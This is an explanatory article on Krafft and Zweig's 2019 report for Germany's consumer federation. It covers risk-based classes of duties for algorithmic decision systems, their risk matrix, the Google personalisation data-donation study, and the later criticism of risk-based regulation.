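# Krafft and Zweig's 2019 proposal to the German consumer federation on transparency of algorithmic decisions

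## The report, its commissioner and the systems it covers

*Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (roughly, "Transparency and traceability of algorithm-based decision processes") is an expert report by the German computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig. They wrote it for the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the umbrella body of Germany's consumer organisations. The report is dated 22 January 2019, and vzbv published it online that May with its own position paper. The report covers algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, software that turns information about a person into one number, such as a credit score.

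Krafft and Zweig argue that the duties of those who run an algorithmic decision system should grow with the risk it poses in the setting where it is used. They sort uses into five classes, from clothing recommendations, which need no ongoing supervision, to uses so dangerous that they should generally not involve learning software.

Krafft and Zweig both worked on these questions at the Algorithm Accountability Lab in Kaiserslautern, which Zweig heads. She came to the subject from network analysis, which has about 60 measures for ranking the nodes of a network by importance. She learned from an article by Steve Borgatti that the right measure depends on what flows through the network, so the measure for a flu infection differs from the one for a piece of news. Nobody can interpret a measure's result without knowing the social process behind it. She extended this idea to data science in general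 and gave her group its present name in 2017. The report applies a similar idea to regulation.

The lab had also tested a system from outside. Before the 2017 federal election, it ran a project with AlgorithmWatch, an organisation Zweig co-founded, in which more than 4,000 volunteers donated their Google results so that the researchers could measure how far Google personalised them. Krafft and Zweig wrote up the findings with Michael Gamer. Krafft had also studied the statistics people use to judge software that predicts reoffending. Zweig sat on the Bundestag's commission of inquiry into artificial intelligence from September 2018, so she was advising parliament while she wrote for the consumer federation.

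She is still a professor at what is now RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, where she set up a degree in socioinformatics, the study of how software and society affect each other. According to RPTU's *Awarding of the Federal Cross of Merit to Prof. Dr. Zweig* (2025), the Federal President was to award her the cross on 1 October 2025 for her part in the public debate about computing. Researchers at the Algorithm Accountability Lab now also run experiments on how people respond to explainable AI, methods that give reasons for a machine's output.

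### Why the federation wanted a report

The federation had set out its first position in December 2017 in the thesis paper *Algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*. It complained that many companies cited trade secrets and refused to explain how their automated decisions came about. It wanted a state-backed control system, made up of several bodies, that could open up and check any "relevant" decision process. A ban would be the last resort. The federation pointed to high-frequency trading as a precedent. German law already required a licence for such trading, made traders label the orders their algorithms generated and let the exchange supervisors inspect the algorithm.

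Not every shopping website would be regulated as strictly as a trading desk, and vzbv wrote in its theses that criteria were still needed for deciding which processes were relevant and which measure suited which case. Krafft and Zweig tried to supply both sets of criteria. They cite the theses for the principle that any measure must be proportionate.

In their coalition agreement of March 2018, the governing parties, CDU, CSU and SPD, promised to make decisions, services and products based on algorithms or AI checkable, especially for unlawful discrimination, disadvantage and fraud. The government's AI strategy, from the same year, also promised to fund research into ways of controlling and tracing algorithmic predictions and decisions. These commitments gave a consumer lobby a chance to influence policy, provided it could say what "checkable" should mean in practice.

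In 2018 vzbv commissioned two reports, a legal one from the jurist Mario Martini and a technical one from Krafft and Zweig. *Algorithmenkontrolle*, vzbv's position paper of May 2019, names both reports and the debate around the 2017 theses as its origins.

### What others had already proposed

Two other proposals existed by the end of 2018. One came from the Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen (SVRV), the council of experts that advises the federal ministry responsible for consumer protection. The other was a study that the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik, GI) wrote for that council.

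The SVRV published its report on consumer scoring in October 2018. It had questioned three credit agencies, ten car insurers and 62 health insurers, and commissioned a telephone survey of more than 2,000 people. Two in three Germans, the survey found, wrongly believed that their occupation and wealth went into their credit score. The lead authors summarise their case in Gigerenzer, Wagner and colleagues (2019), *Verbraucher-Scoring*. Providers should tell consumers every feature that enters a score and the weight it carries. (Some members of the council disagreed with "every".)

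Krafft and Zweig also wanted published error rates and independent checks, because German law required only a scientifically recognised statistical method. As Gigerenzer and colleagues point out, a method can meet this requirement and still predict badly or treat one group unfairly if the data or the choice of features is poor.

GI's study was broader in scope. According to Krafft and Zweig, the society wanted operators to register ADM systems of every kind with a supervisory body and proposed an agency for algorithmic decisions. It also recommended a legal right to test such systems, in which an inspector varies the inputs and observes how the outputs change. The SVRV proposed its own version of the agency, a "digital agency". Krafft and Zweig support the idea of an agency in either form.

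Krafft and Zweig criticize the GI and SVRV studies for differentiating too little between the risks of different systems. They make this criticism in one sentence, and it applies more to GI than to the SVRV. A duty to register every system would cover a shop's system for suggesting patterned dresses as well as a bank's system for refusing mortgages. Krafft and Zweig see no general need to register harmless systems, but they would consider it for the riskiest systems still in use.

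The SVRV, by contrast, concentrated on credit, car insurance and health, where a wrong score already harms people. It also distinguished scores that predict behaviour from scores meant to steer it, and ordinary scores from a "superscore" that merges several areas of life. Neither distinction is a scale of risk, so the complaint is partly justified. Krafft and Zweig add that watching every system closely would take effort out of all proportion to the benefit and would hold back innovation.

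### What counts as an ADM system

The report defines an ADM system as one that receives information about people and their behaviour and applies a fixed set of instructions, an algorithm, to produce a single number, which Krafft and Zweig call "the actual decision".

Krafft and Zweig call it scoring when the number could in principle differ for every person, so that the system can rank people. Their example is the credit score from Schufa, a German credit agency. They call it classification when the possible results are fixed in advance, as when a car insurer puts a driver into one of 39 no-claims classes.

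In their report, Gigerenzer and colleagues define scoring differently, as any number assigned to a person to predict or steer behaviour. Under that definition, a no-claims class would also count.

If experts write the system's rules, for instance as a decision tree, the result is an expert system. Otherwise a machine-learning algorithm derives the rules from records of past customers. Credit scoring went through both stages long before AI became a public concern. Early mail-order firms counted how many conditions on a list each customer met. In 1941 David Durand applied discriminant analysis, a statistical technique, to records of past loans to find which features separated the borrowers who repaid from those who did not.

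A made-up lender shows how the learned kind works. It holds records of 10,000 old loans. For each one it knows how many payments the borrower had missed before (*m*), how many other loans were running (*n*), and whether the borrower repaid. The last item is the ground truth, the known outcome from which the machine learns. A learning procedure such as logistic regression, which is in real use for credit scores, looks for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make this formula fit the old outcomes best:

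*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b·m* + *c·n*))

Here *p* is the estimated probability of default. Suppose the procedure arrives at *a* = −3, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3. A new applicant with one missed payment and two other loans then gets a *p* of about 17%. With three missed payments and the same two loans, *p* would be 50%. These percentages are scores, and if the lender rejects everyone above 20%, it turns them into a classification with two classes.

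The loan example involves two algorithms. The first worked out from the old loans how much a missed payment should count, and the second puts the new applicant's details into the formula, which is a line of arithmetic. Krafft and Zweig call the first the learning procedure and say that, in the great majority of cases, this procedure and the rules it finds are what need control.

Krafft and Zweig give a medical example of what can go wrong. The Canadian start-up Winterlight Labs sold a test that looked for signs of Alzheimer's and other neurological diseases in the way people answered simple questions. It had trained the software on native English speakers with a particular dialect. The patients among them struggled to find words, so the software learned to associate short pauses with the disease. People who were less fluent in English, or in the dialect, also paused, and the software marked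 them as ill. Checking that the program applied its rule correctly would not have revealed the problem, because the rule itself was wrong.

Krafft and Zweig count the training data with its ground truth, the statistical model that holds the rules, and the quality measure as parts of a learned system, along with the program itself. The quality measure is the statistic the developers used to decide that the system had learned enough. In the lender's case, it might be the share of old loans whose outcomes the system predicts correctly.

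Krafft and Zweig cover systems that inform a human decision as well as those that decide alone. But one phrase in their definition goes too far by equating the system's number with the decision, which would seem to exclude a system whose score a bank clerk looks at before deciding. They plainly don't intend that exclusion. Credit is the obvious reason to include such systems, since vzbv observes that the bank employee very often takes the final decision only as a formality.

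### Whom the scheme covers

German law defines a consumer as a person who makes a contract with a business mainly for private purposes. Krafft and Zweig include people who use search engines and social networks, even though they pay nothing. They argue that using such a service also involves a contract with the provider, which is nearly always a company.

Companies use their assessments of people in several ways. An assessment can determine whether somebody gets a service at all, such as insurance or the option to pay by invoice. It can change the service itself, as with a personalised news feed. It can also be used to sort users for advertisers, which is how most "free" services make money. A report limited to paying customers would cover the first use but miss much of the other two, so including people who do not pay extends the report's reach.

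Krafft and Zweig also say that the scheme works wherever software assesses people, including at work, in schools and universities, and in the tax and justice systems. Their reason is partly that if consumer law, labour law and university regulations each set their own technical rules for the same kind of software, the rules would be harder to understand and enforce. They want one general legal approach, with the details filled in for each field. They concede that workplaces and courts raise further questions, such as those about data protection and employee protection, that rules about the technology won't settle.

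The extension is reasonable in terms of harm, since a wrong number can damage an employee or a defendant at least as badly as a borrower. It fits less well with the other thing Krafft and Zweig measure, a person's chance of a second judgement. A defendant can't switch court systems the way a shopper can switch shops, so outside the market that chance depends almost entirely on human review.

The definition has become dated. It already fitted some of the report's own cases loosely. An upload filter, which checks posts for copyright violations, assesses a picture or a comment, and only indirectly the person who posted it. In May 2019, before general-purpose chatbots, vzbv could still write that the systems people discussed as artificial intelligence generally fell under its own, similar working definition. A chatbot returns text on whatever subject the user brings up, and in most conversations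 it produces no number about anybody. The definition covers a chatbot only in particular uses, such as when a landlord has it rate applicants for a flat from one to ten. It does not cover a chatbot's advice about debts or symptoms, however much harm bad advice might do.

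## How the report judges risk

Krafft and Zweig argue for tying duties to risk because the same software can do very different amounts of harm depending on where people use it, and because inspection is costly. They conclude that regulators should judge a system by its use rather than its technique, and that each level of scrutiny should cover as few systems as possible.

Krafft and Zweig offer the link between risk and control as a hypothesis, and they give no figures for what inspection would cost. It is still plausible that inspection uses up limited resources, since a consumer body that spends its time testing clothing recommendations has less time for credit scores. The premise that harm does not depend on the technique matters more, because if it did, a regulator could simply list the dangerous techniques.

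### One technique, different harm

Online shops use recommender systems, which find customers with similar purchases and suggest to one what another has bought. A news site can use the same technique to choose articles for each reader. A bad clothing suggestion wastes a few seconds of a shopper's time, while a one-sided selection of news can harden the political views of many people. In advertising for medical services, a vulnerable person might follow a recommendation for an untested treatment. Krafft and Zweig suggest that it might be better not to use learning systems for such advertising at all.

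The comparison between a clothing recommender and a news recommender is a good argument against regulating by technique, but it doesn't show that a single system can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. By Krafft and Zweig's own definition, a system includes its training data and the model it has learned. The two recommenders learn from different data, so they are different systems even though they share a technique.

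Krafft and Zweig give an example from YouTube. The writer James Bridle started videos for small children and let autoplay choose what came next. The titles became increasingly cryptic, and many of the videos seemed to consist of randomly spliced clips. Bridle suspected that some accounts were making videos purely so that YouTube would recommend them. An adult who dislikes a suggestion can click away, but a toddler whose parents have left them in front of a running screen can't pick something else, so the videos didn't have to be any good.

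Krafft and Zweig say that the data, the system and its results are the same for both audiences and that only the possible harm differs. The claim about results is too strong, because someone who starts with a nursery rhyme will presumably get different suggestions from someone who starts with a football match. Bridle's account of who made the videos was also only a hypothesis. The comparison is still valid without either claim, since a disturbing video does more harm to a viewer who can't stop it. It remains unclear which duties YouTube should have when it runs one system for both audiences.

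The risk can also change while the software stays the same. Some car insurers track how their customers drive and set premiums accordingly. A wrong assessment hurts poorer drivers more, but in 2019 anyone could still choose an ordinary policy, so Krafft and Zweig saw no harm to society yet. They write that a ban might even become necessary if the market changed.

### Socioinformatic analysis

Krafft and Zweig propose a socioinformatic analysis to estimate the harm a use could do. This analysis covers the software together with the people and institutions around it. The analyst begins by listing everyone who could suffer, cause, increase or reduce the harm. The list always includes the people the system assesses, those who act on its results, those who used to make the decision, and those who benefit, usually the company or the state. The analyst also has to look at competing systems and the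 law on inspecting decisions.

The second step is to work out how these people will change their behaviour. Staff who use a system will probably follow its results more and more. This can help customers. For example, a bank clerk who would refuse a slightly risky loan for fear of blame may grant it if the software recommends it. But it can also do harm. The American justice system uses a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending, even though it was wrong about 80% of the people it rated as a high risk for violent crime.

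Some of the people being judged will try to manipulate a score that decides whether they get a loan or insurance, and publishing the rules makes this easier. People gain most from manipulation when only a few systems serve the whole market, and Krafft and Zweig also want closer control in such markets. They therefore want to settle case by case who receives which information, since an inspector may need details that would be unwise to publish.

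Krafft and Zweig's main example of the analysis is airline seating. They cite a passenger survey in which 35% of Ryanair customers who did not pay extra to sit with their group were separated from it. The average across airlines was 18%. Passengers were annoyed, but the harm to each was small and hard to measure.

Then the Royal Aeronautical Society published a study of emergency evacuations. Members of a separated family move towards each other, sometimes against the flow of people heading for the exits, which can delay the evacuation considerably. Separating families could therefore harm everyone on board, including passengers who paid to reserve their seats. Krafft and Zweig conclude that seat allocation needs permanent monitoring.

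The example shows why the wider view is useful, but not how large the danger is. The survey figures cover groups of every kind, so they don't show how many children sat away from their parents. It also took aviation specialists to spot the problem, and a regulator without their knowledge could miss it even after asking all the right questions about who might be affected.

### The risk matrix

Krafft and Zweig put each use of a system on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis shows harm potential, which they describe in words and which can be written as a sum:

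*H* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ + *S*

Each *h* is the harm that wrong decisions could do to one person. *S* is any harm to society beyond these individual harms.

With credit scoring, both parts are large. A reliable payer with a bad score may be unable to build a house. If the scores are too generous, banks will eventually stop lending, and if they are too strict, people miss economic opportunities. (Much of that last harm is arguably in the sum already, since each missed opportunity is somebody's.)

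Upload filters mainly affect *S*. In September 2018 the European Parliament backed a copyright rule that would make most platforms liable for what their users post, and Krafft and Zweig expected platforms to respond by filtering every comment and picture. Losing one comment does a user little harm. But filters make many mistakes, and platforms that fear penalties will block too much, so society could lose an open forum for discussion.

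The individual harms can add up even when errors are rare. In *Fragen und Lösungen zur ethischen Digitalisierung*, her slides for a talk in May 2019, Zweig gives the example of an American system for identifying terrorists, which had a false-positive rate of only 0.008%. In a population of 55 million, that comes to 4,400 innocent suspects in a search for a few hundred terrorists.

The vertical axis shows how easily a person can get a second judgement. Ideally, competing providers use different systems, so a customer misjudged by one can try another. A monopoly removes this option, but an appeal to a human can make up for it. For example, some German states already check income tax returns automatically. A taxpayer can't choose another tax office but can object at any time, and an official then reviews the case. Krafft and Zweig say that the second judgement should come from a human in important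 cases.

Product recommendations go in the green top left corner because they do little harm and there are plenty of other shops. The "China Citizen Score", which Krafft and Zweig expected from 2020, goes in the red bottom right corner. They describe it as a single number for each citizen, calculated from data such as loan repayments, social contacts, criminal offences and movements caught on camera. Someone with a low score could lose the right to travel abroad or work in certain professions. The state would have a monopoly on the score, nobody could get a second judgement, and the harm to society would far exceed the sum of the individual errors.

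China did not introduce such a score in 2020. Later research found a collection of separate schemes: court blacklists of people who had not paid their debts, compliance records for companies, and local pilots, some of which awarded points. The travel bans were real, but they came from the blacklists, not from a low national score. The example still shows what kind of system belongs in the red corner, but it was a weak analysis of a system in its actual setting because Krafft and Zweig relied on a government plan and commentary about it.

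A more general problem with the matrix is how it treats harm to society. Krafft and Zweig say that competition softens the impact of harm, which is often true for an individual but less so for society. With fake news, their own example, a reader can leave a social network full of false stories but still has to live with an election that those stories influenced. A second judgement protects the person who gets it but does much less to reduce harm to society (*S*).

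### Many shops, one score

A hypothetical example, not from Krafft and Zweig's report, tests the vertical axis further. Suppose many online shops buy the same credit score to decide which customers may pay by invoice. A customer whom one shop wrongly refuses can switch to another within seconds, but the next shop will use the same score and refuse her too.

If three shops use the same score, and it wrongly rejects 10% of reliable customers, all three will reject that same 10%. With three scores that had the same error rate but independent errors, all three shops would reject only 0.1% of reliable customers (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Different scores may still share errors if they use the same false record of an unpaid bill.

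Krafft and Zweig's proposal covers this case if a regulator reads it closely, because its test is whether there are competitors that use different systems. The axis label in Zweig's slides is easier to misapply. It runs from "many providers, easy switching" to "monopoly", and a regulator who only counted shops would wrongly place this case near the "many providers" end. To place it correctly, the regulator has to find out who supplies the scores. Appealing to an employee would help only if the employee could look beyond the score.

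### Disagreement and missing information

The matrix has no units and no marked boundaries between classes. Anyone who adds up harms has to decide how many deleted comments are as harmful as one refused mortgage. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), an article from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists this kind of aggregation among the critical value choices in regulating AI by risk, along with how to balance conflicting values and how much risk to accept.

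Even the choice of axes is a judgement. Krafft and Zweig's matrix has no axis for opacity. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* also uses a matrix, but one axis is the risk in the system itself, such as how hard its results are to interpret, and the other is the risk in the application. A dating app that nobody can interpret has a high system risk but a low application risk, and it ends up in the green area.

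Krafft and Zweig admit that people with different views will place the same system differently. They write that the Chinese government would put the citizen score much further to the left because it would see benefits that far outweigh the harm. But the axis is supposed to measure harm alone. If benefits can move a system to the left, a company could argue that its profitable but harmful system belongs there too. It would be clearer to rate the harm first and then ask whether the benefits justify it.

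When people disagree about a system, Krafft and Zweig propose a workshop where all the important parties rate its risk together and explain their reasons. For a first series of workshops, they suggest inviting consumer advocates, social media companies, start-ups, politicians and legal scholars. The participants should largely agree by the end. The discussion would reveal hidden assumptions and let a company correct mistakes about how its system works. But Krafft and Zweig don't say what happens if the participants can't agree, and a company facing expensive duties has a strong reason not to. Participants could also agree on a wrong rating. Before the evacuation study, a workshop on airline seating might well have agreed that the harm was trivial.

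If a regulator knows too little about a system to rate it, Krafft and Zweig say, the regulator has to assume the worst case, which can put the system in a higher class. This is why they rate Facebook's news feed as riskier than Google's search engine, whose personalisation outsiders can measure. The rule gives companies a reason to disclose information, since a company that proves its system is fairly harmless can avoid stricter duties.

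The worst-case rule needs a limit, because people with enough imagination can think of a terrible outcome for almost any system, and harmless systems don't have to disclose anything that would rule it out. Krafft and Zweig don't apply the rule to clothing recommendations, where they think it's obvious that little can go wrong. They would investigate afterwards if, for example, a shop seemed to be advertising more expensive goods to one group. So the rule applies only once somebody has a reason to suspect serious harm, and the report doesn't say how strong that reason has to be.

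### The later version of the matrix

Krafft and Zweig revised the scheme with the political scientist Pascal König. *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, published online in 2020 in *Regulation & Governance*, keeps the five classes, numbered 0 to 4, and names them after ways of holding a system to account. Class 0 relies on the market, class 1 on checks of outcomes, class 2 on checks of the system's objectives, and class 3 on checks of the whole process. Class 4 still means that a system should not be used.

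Krafft and colleagues keep the harm axis but clarify that it covers only the harm from avoidably bad decisions, since every system and every human will make some wrong ones. They replace the other axis, re-evaluation, with the "scope for agency loss", a term from economics. An agent acts for somebody else, as an estate agent does for a seller, and agency loss is the gap between what the agent does and what that person can legitimately expect. Here, the agent is the ADM system, together with those who build and run it.

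Four things affect how large this gap can become. Two come from the old axis: whether people can switch to another system and whether a human still reviews the decision. Krafft and colleagues add two that the old axis left out: whether the system is complex enough to learn something nobody intended, and whether people can judge the results for themselves. For example, a shopper can tell whether she likes the clothes a shop has sent, but a patient can't easily tell whether a cancer diagnosis is right.

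This is an improvement, but it makes the axis harder to use because there is no rule for combining the four factors. Krafft and colleagues reject hard thresholds. They argue that the matrix gives an overview and can't replace a regulator's detailed look at each case. They also soften the worst-case rule, saying that uncertainty may justify stricter regulation but doesn't automatically mean assuming the worst.

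At least one example has become harder to classify. In 2019, Krafft and Zweig assigned class 3 to the system that decides who sees which election advertisement. In the later article, political advertising aimed at narrow groups appears under class 4, as a practice some people want to ban.

### Criticism of risk classes

Most recent criticism of risk classes concerns the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that also ties duties to levels of risk. Unlike the matrix, the law itself lists many of the risky uses. Some of the problems critics raise would also affect Krafft and Zweig's scheme.

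People find it hard to classify systems even with a list. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large international company classify AI systems under the Act, using an online tool with a series of fixed questions. The researchers observed 11 of them, and the other 67 used the tool alone. Participants struggled with the legal definitions and with what the law covers, though explanations and practical examples helped. They all worked for one company, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Anyone using the matrix would have to estimate the harm without fixed questions like the tool's.

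Classes can also overlap. The European Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of four risk levels, which Gasiola criticises as an oversimplification in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025). The pyramid's "limited risk" level is a set of transparency duties that apply alongside the other levels. Companies that misunderstand the levels may do needless work or leave real risks unaddressed. Krafft and Zweig avoid the problem of overlapping classes because each of their classes includes all the duties of the classes below it.

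A company that rates its own system has an interest in a low rating. The Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the EU has set no method for calculating it. If providers choose the method themselves, they can engage in what they call "risk hacking", and their systems may be placed in too low a class. The worst-case rule discourages this, because a company that withholds information risks a higher class. But a company could still disclose only the favourable facts, so somebody else would have to check them.

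Another objection applies to the whole risk-based approach. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the AI Act protects human rights less well because it starts from risks, whereas data protection law starts from rights that everyone has. If a low-risk system violates a person's rights, that person is no less wronged because such cases are rare. The objection is weaker against Krafft and Zweig because they want to add to the transparency that data protection law already requires, not replace it, although the extra protection would still depend on the system's class.

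Finally, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that a harmless system can become dangerous once somebody builds it into a larger decision process, and that companies can split up or rename a risky system to avoid the rules. Krafft and Zweig's proposal handles the first problem better than a law that classifies products, because it rates each use separately. But somebody still has to notice that the use has changed. In class 0, where no one monitors the system continuously, that may not happen until people have been harmed.

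## What operators must disclose and what inspectors may check

Krafft and Zweig distinguish between two duties, transparency and traceability (*Nachvollziehbarkeit*). Transparency requires an operator to provide information, for example about how a system learned and what data it uses. People can form a rough judgement from this information, but they can't necessarily check it. Traceability requires the operator to give an inspector enough access to check. The lender from the earlier example would provide transparency by saying that it trained its software on its own old loans, and traceability by handing over the 10,000 loan records so that an inspector can look for errors in them.

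In German consumer protection, *nachvollziehbar* has the weaker meaning that a consumer can follow the explanation. The stricter meaning is useful here because a consumer can also follow a false explanation.

Explainable AI gives reasons for a single decision, so a bank could give every loan applicant a clear reason and still treat one group worse overall. Krafft and colleagues point out in a later article with König that an explanation doesn't show whether the developers took enough care to reduce bias, which an individual can hardly detect alone.

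The five cumulative classes combine these duties.

### Class 0: checks only on suspicion

Operators of class 0 systems, such as those that advertise clothes, have no standing duties, and inspectors act only if they suspect harm. In the earlier example of a shop that seems to show one group more expensive goods, inspectors would compare the average prices shown to each group and check whether chance could explain the difference. If they found harm, they would treat it like any other deception of consumers and reassess the system's risk.

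The shop has to offer inspectors an interface only once its system has moved up to class 1, and the system moves up only after inspectors have found something. This creates a practical problem, because until then they have to collect the prices from outside.

As a rule of thumb, Krafft and Zweig put a system in at least class 1 if it is part of a decision process that has to meet legal requirements. Taken literally, this rule would leave almost nothing in class 0, because even a clothes shop has to obey data protection law and the rules on misleading advertising.

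The rule makes more sense if "legal requirements" means limits on what a decision may be based on, such as the ban on rejecting job applicants because of their age. Clothing recommendations would then usually stay in class 0. The boundary would still be unclear in cases like the expensive clothes, where the shop is suspected of treating groups unequally.

### Class 1: testing from outside

In class 1, the operator has to name its quality measure and report how well the system scores on it. There are more than 20 such measures, and the choice gives some idea of what the operator wants the system to achieve. The operator also has to name the learning procedure, because each procedure relies on assumptions about the data that may not hold in a particular use. Finally, the operator has to describe the system's role in the decision, including whether a person or the software makes the final decision.

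Finally, the operator has to provide an interface for black-box analysis, in which inspectors compare a system's inputs and outputs without seeing how it works inside. GI also recommended this kind of testing. Krafft and Zweig credit Nicholas Diakopoulos, a journalism scholar, with bringing the method from software engineering into public debate in 2014.

Krafft and Zweig use the example of Google's search engine, which met only some of these duties at the time. Google published more than 150 pages of instructions for the people it employs to rate search results, but it kept the ratings secret. Krafft and Zweig praise the instructions as more than the class requires, but the duty as they describe it also covers the result, so Google did not fully meet it. Google explained that the whole process is automatic, from scanning the web to ranking the pages. It said almost nothing about the learning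 procedure and offered no interface for research.

### The data donation study

Before the 2017 federal election, the researchers therefore had to find their own way to test whether Google created filter bubbles. This is Eli Pariser's term for situations in which software shows people mainly news that matches their existing views. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) describes the method and results. Six of Germany's state media authorities commissioned the project, and Spiegel Online helped recruit volunteers.

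The volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians. It searched Google and Google News every four hours if the browser was open, and sent the first page of results to the researchers. Because everyone searched for the same names at the same times, the researchers could compare the results directly.

The often-quoted figure of more than 4,000 donors refers to 4,384 installations. An early version of the Firefox plug-in gave all its users the same identification number, so the researchers discarded its data. They also removed faulty lists and lists made up mostly of foreign websites. This left 1,705 users for Google search and 1,550 for Google News. The analysis covered 27 days in the five weeks before the election.

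For each pair of users, the researchers counted the links that both had received. In searches for politicians, the lists had about nine links on average, leaving aside the news items at the top of the page, and two users typically shared between seven and eight of them. For Angela Merkel, the calculation was:

9.02 links per list − 7.88 shared links = 1.14 links that could be personalised

Results for party searches differed more, by two to almost four links. Much of this difference came from location, since Google showed people the websites of local party branches. When the researchers removed the clearly regional links, the difference fell from 3.1 to 1.0 for the Greens and from 3.6 to 1.8 for the CDU. It hardly fell for the CSU, which is active only in Bavaria, where the study had few donors because of the summer holidays. On Google News, two users had 17 or 18 of 20 articles about a politician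 in common.

Some lists had almost nothing in common with the rest, most likely because of the user's language setting. A user in France who searched for "AfD", for example, also got results about the French development agency, which has the same initials. In the cases they checked by hand, the researchers found no group that received drastically different political views.

The study is good evidence that Google did not show most of these users very different political results. Some differences between lists came from location or language, so the differences overstate how many links Google personalised. However, the count of shared links leaves out their order, which matters because people pay more attention to links near the top. In searches for Merkel, 27% of pairs of users received the same links, but only 9% received them in the same order.

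Low personalisation also doesn't mean the selection is balanced, since Google could show everyone the same one-sided list. Krafft and colleagues compared how often news sites appeared with how many people visited them. The newspaper site welt.de appeared about 16 times as often as expected from its audience size. But they warn against reading much into such figures, since many people visit a news site only because Google has sent them there.

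### Why Google and Facebook ended up in different classes

Krafft and Zweig put Google search in class 1 for filter bubbles only, because personalisation was low. They require black-box tests to keep confirming this result for a representative group of users and a wide range of searches. The 2017 study didn't meet this condition, since its users were volunteers and it covered 16 search terms over a few weeks, so the classification was provisional from the start.

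Facebook's news feed went into class 2 under the worst-case rule because outsiders could hardly measure it. Software can easily read a search results page, and everyone can enter the same search term. But a news feed mixes political posts with private messages from friends, and Facebook offered no interface for retrieving only the political content. Researchers would have had to ask users either for access to everything or for screenshots, which somebody would have had to describe by hand.

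The higher class would help solve this problem because it includes the class 1 duty to provide an interface. If tests then showed little personalisation, the news feed could arguably be moved to a lower class. Krafft and colleagues had suggested such a system in 2018, in which society would demand a deeper look only if black-box tests found a high degree of personalisation. But this reasoning works only for filter bubbles, because a feed that showed everyone the same false story would also show little personalisation.

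### Class 2: checking the operator's figures

Class 2 is for systems that can do serious harm and give people few chances to get a second judgement. The example is StepStone, an online job board that chooses which job advertisements each user sees. If it showed some jobs only to young people, this could be unlawful age discrimination.

The operator has to name the characteristics it uses, such as age or qualifications, and say where the data come from. Inspectors can then look for characteristics that the system shouldn't use and for obvious substitutes for them, such as orders from a chemist's shop, which can reveal a customer's gender. Krafft and Zweig knew of no publication in which StepStone disclosed its data, its quality measure or its results.

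A list of the characteristics a system uses reveals only the obvious substitutes for protected ones such as age. Inspectors need to know users' ages to find out whether older users see fewer good jobs, so an operator that deletes this data to avoid discrimination can make it harder to find.

The other new duty is to provide the system's results in a form that lets inspectors recalculate the quality figures. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 loan applicants would default. System A flags nobody as a risk, while System B flags 80 people, 40 of whom would default. Both systems are right about 950 applicants, but only System B identifies any of the people who would default.

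| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 0 | 40 |
| Defaulters missed | 50 | 10 |
| Reliable applicants flagged by mistake | 0 | 40 |
| Correct predictions out of 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

Both operators can truthfully report 95% accuracy as their quality measure. But system A is useless because it finds none of the applicants who would not repay. System B finds 80% of them, although half of the people it flags would have repaid. Anyone who has each applicant's prediction and outcome can see this difference immediately.

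Krafft and Zweig word the duty slightly too narrowly, because it requires only the data needed to recalculate the operator's chosen quality measure. A lender could comply by listing each prediction as right or wrong, which would confirm the 95% and hide the problem. The 2020 article by Krafft and colleagues is clearer that inspectors should be able to compare the result with those of other quality measures.

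A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so even complete records contain outcomes only for the people it accepted.

### Where traceability begins

Krafft and Zweig are inconsistent about which class first requires traceability. In their chapter on definitions, they call black-box analysis one of the first methods that can create traceability, which would put the requirement in class 1, but in their section on class 2 they write that traceability is first required there.

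In the loan example, an inspector with a black-box interface would soon notice that system A never flags anybody. But suppose system C flags 80 people, as system B does, and only 10 of them would default. Its accuracy is 89%, but its operator falsely reports 95%. The inspector can't tell which of the people flagged by B and C were real risks. Inventing test applicants doesn't help, because nobody knows whether an invented person would repay.

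A test can show that an answer is wrong only if somebody knows the right one, which software testers call the oracle problem. In class 1, inspectors can therefore trace how a system behaves, for example whether it gives different scores to two applicants who differ only in gender. They can generally trace the operator's claims about quality only in class 2, where they also get the outcomes.

A black-box tester also can't be sure what caused a result if the system uses information the tester can't see or change, such as a person's earlier clicks. *Black-Box Testing and Auditing of Bias in ADM Systems* (2024) criticises research on testing for rarely addressing the needs of those who have to investigate a suspected bias, such as affected people, NGOs and public authorities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as a useful starting point but agrees that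 access to the source code or the model's internal values allows deeper examination.

Researchers are also working on cases where inspectors can't enter any data. In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues propose a statistical test for a finished ranking of people, such as job applicants. It checks whether gender or race still affects a person's position after accounting for the features that matter for the task. This could help where an operator offers no interface, but the inspector would still need the ranking, along with the gender or race and the task-related features of the people in it.

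### Class 3: opening the system

The example for class 3 is software that decides who sees which election advertisements. German broadcasting rules gave every party with at least one approved state list access to advertising slots on radio and television. Krafft and Zweig want to apply the same principle online, because software that favours or neglects a party, even by accident, could do great harm to society.

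The operator must give inspectors the actual training data, so that they can look for measurement errors and check that the operator has removed discriminatory characteristics. It must also make the learning procedure traceable. It can do this by disclosing the settings, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree, so that inspectors can repeat the training with the same data. It can also do this through a code audit, in which inspectors receive a certified copy of the program, including the code that trained the model and the finished model. The proposal requires this much access because black-box tests only show how a system will probably behave.

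Published code can be useless if nobody can read it, as happened when the French state released its software for calculating income tax. The program had about 17,000 variables and 1,000 functions, and the tax authority had written it in its own language, M. The authority did not publish the compiler, which turns the code into a program a computer can run, so researchers couldn't test the software until hackathon participants built one.

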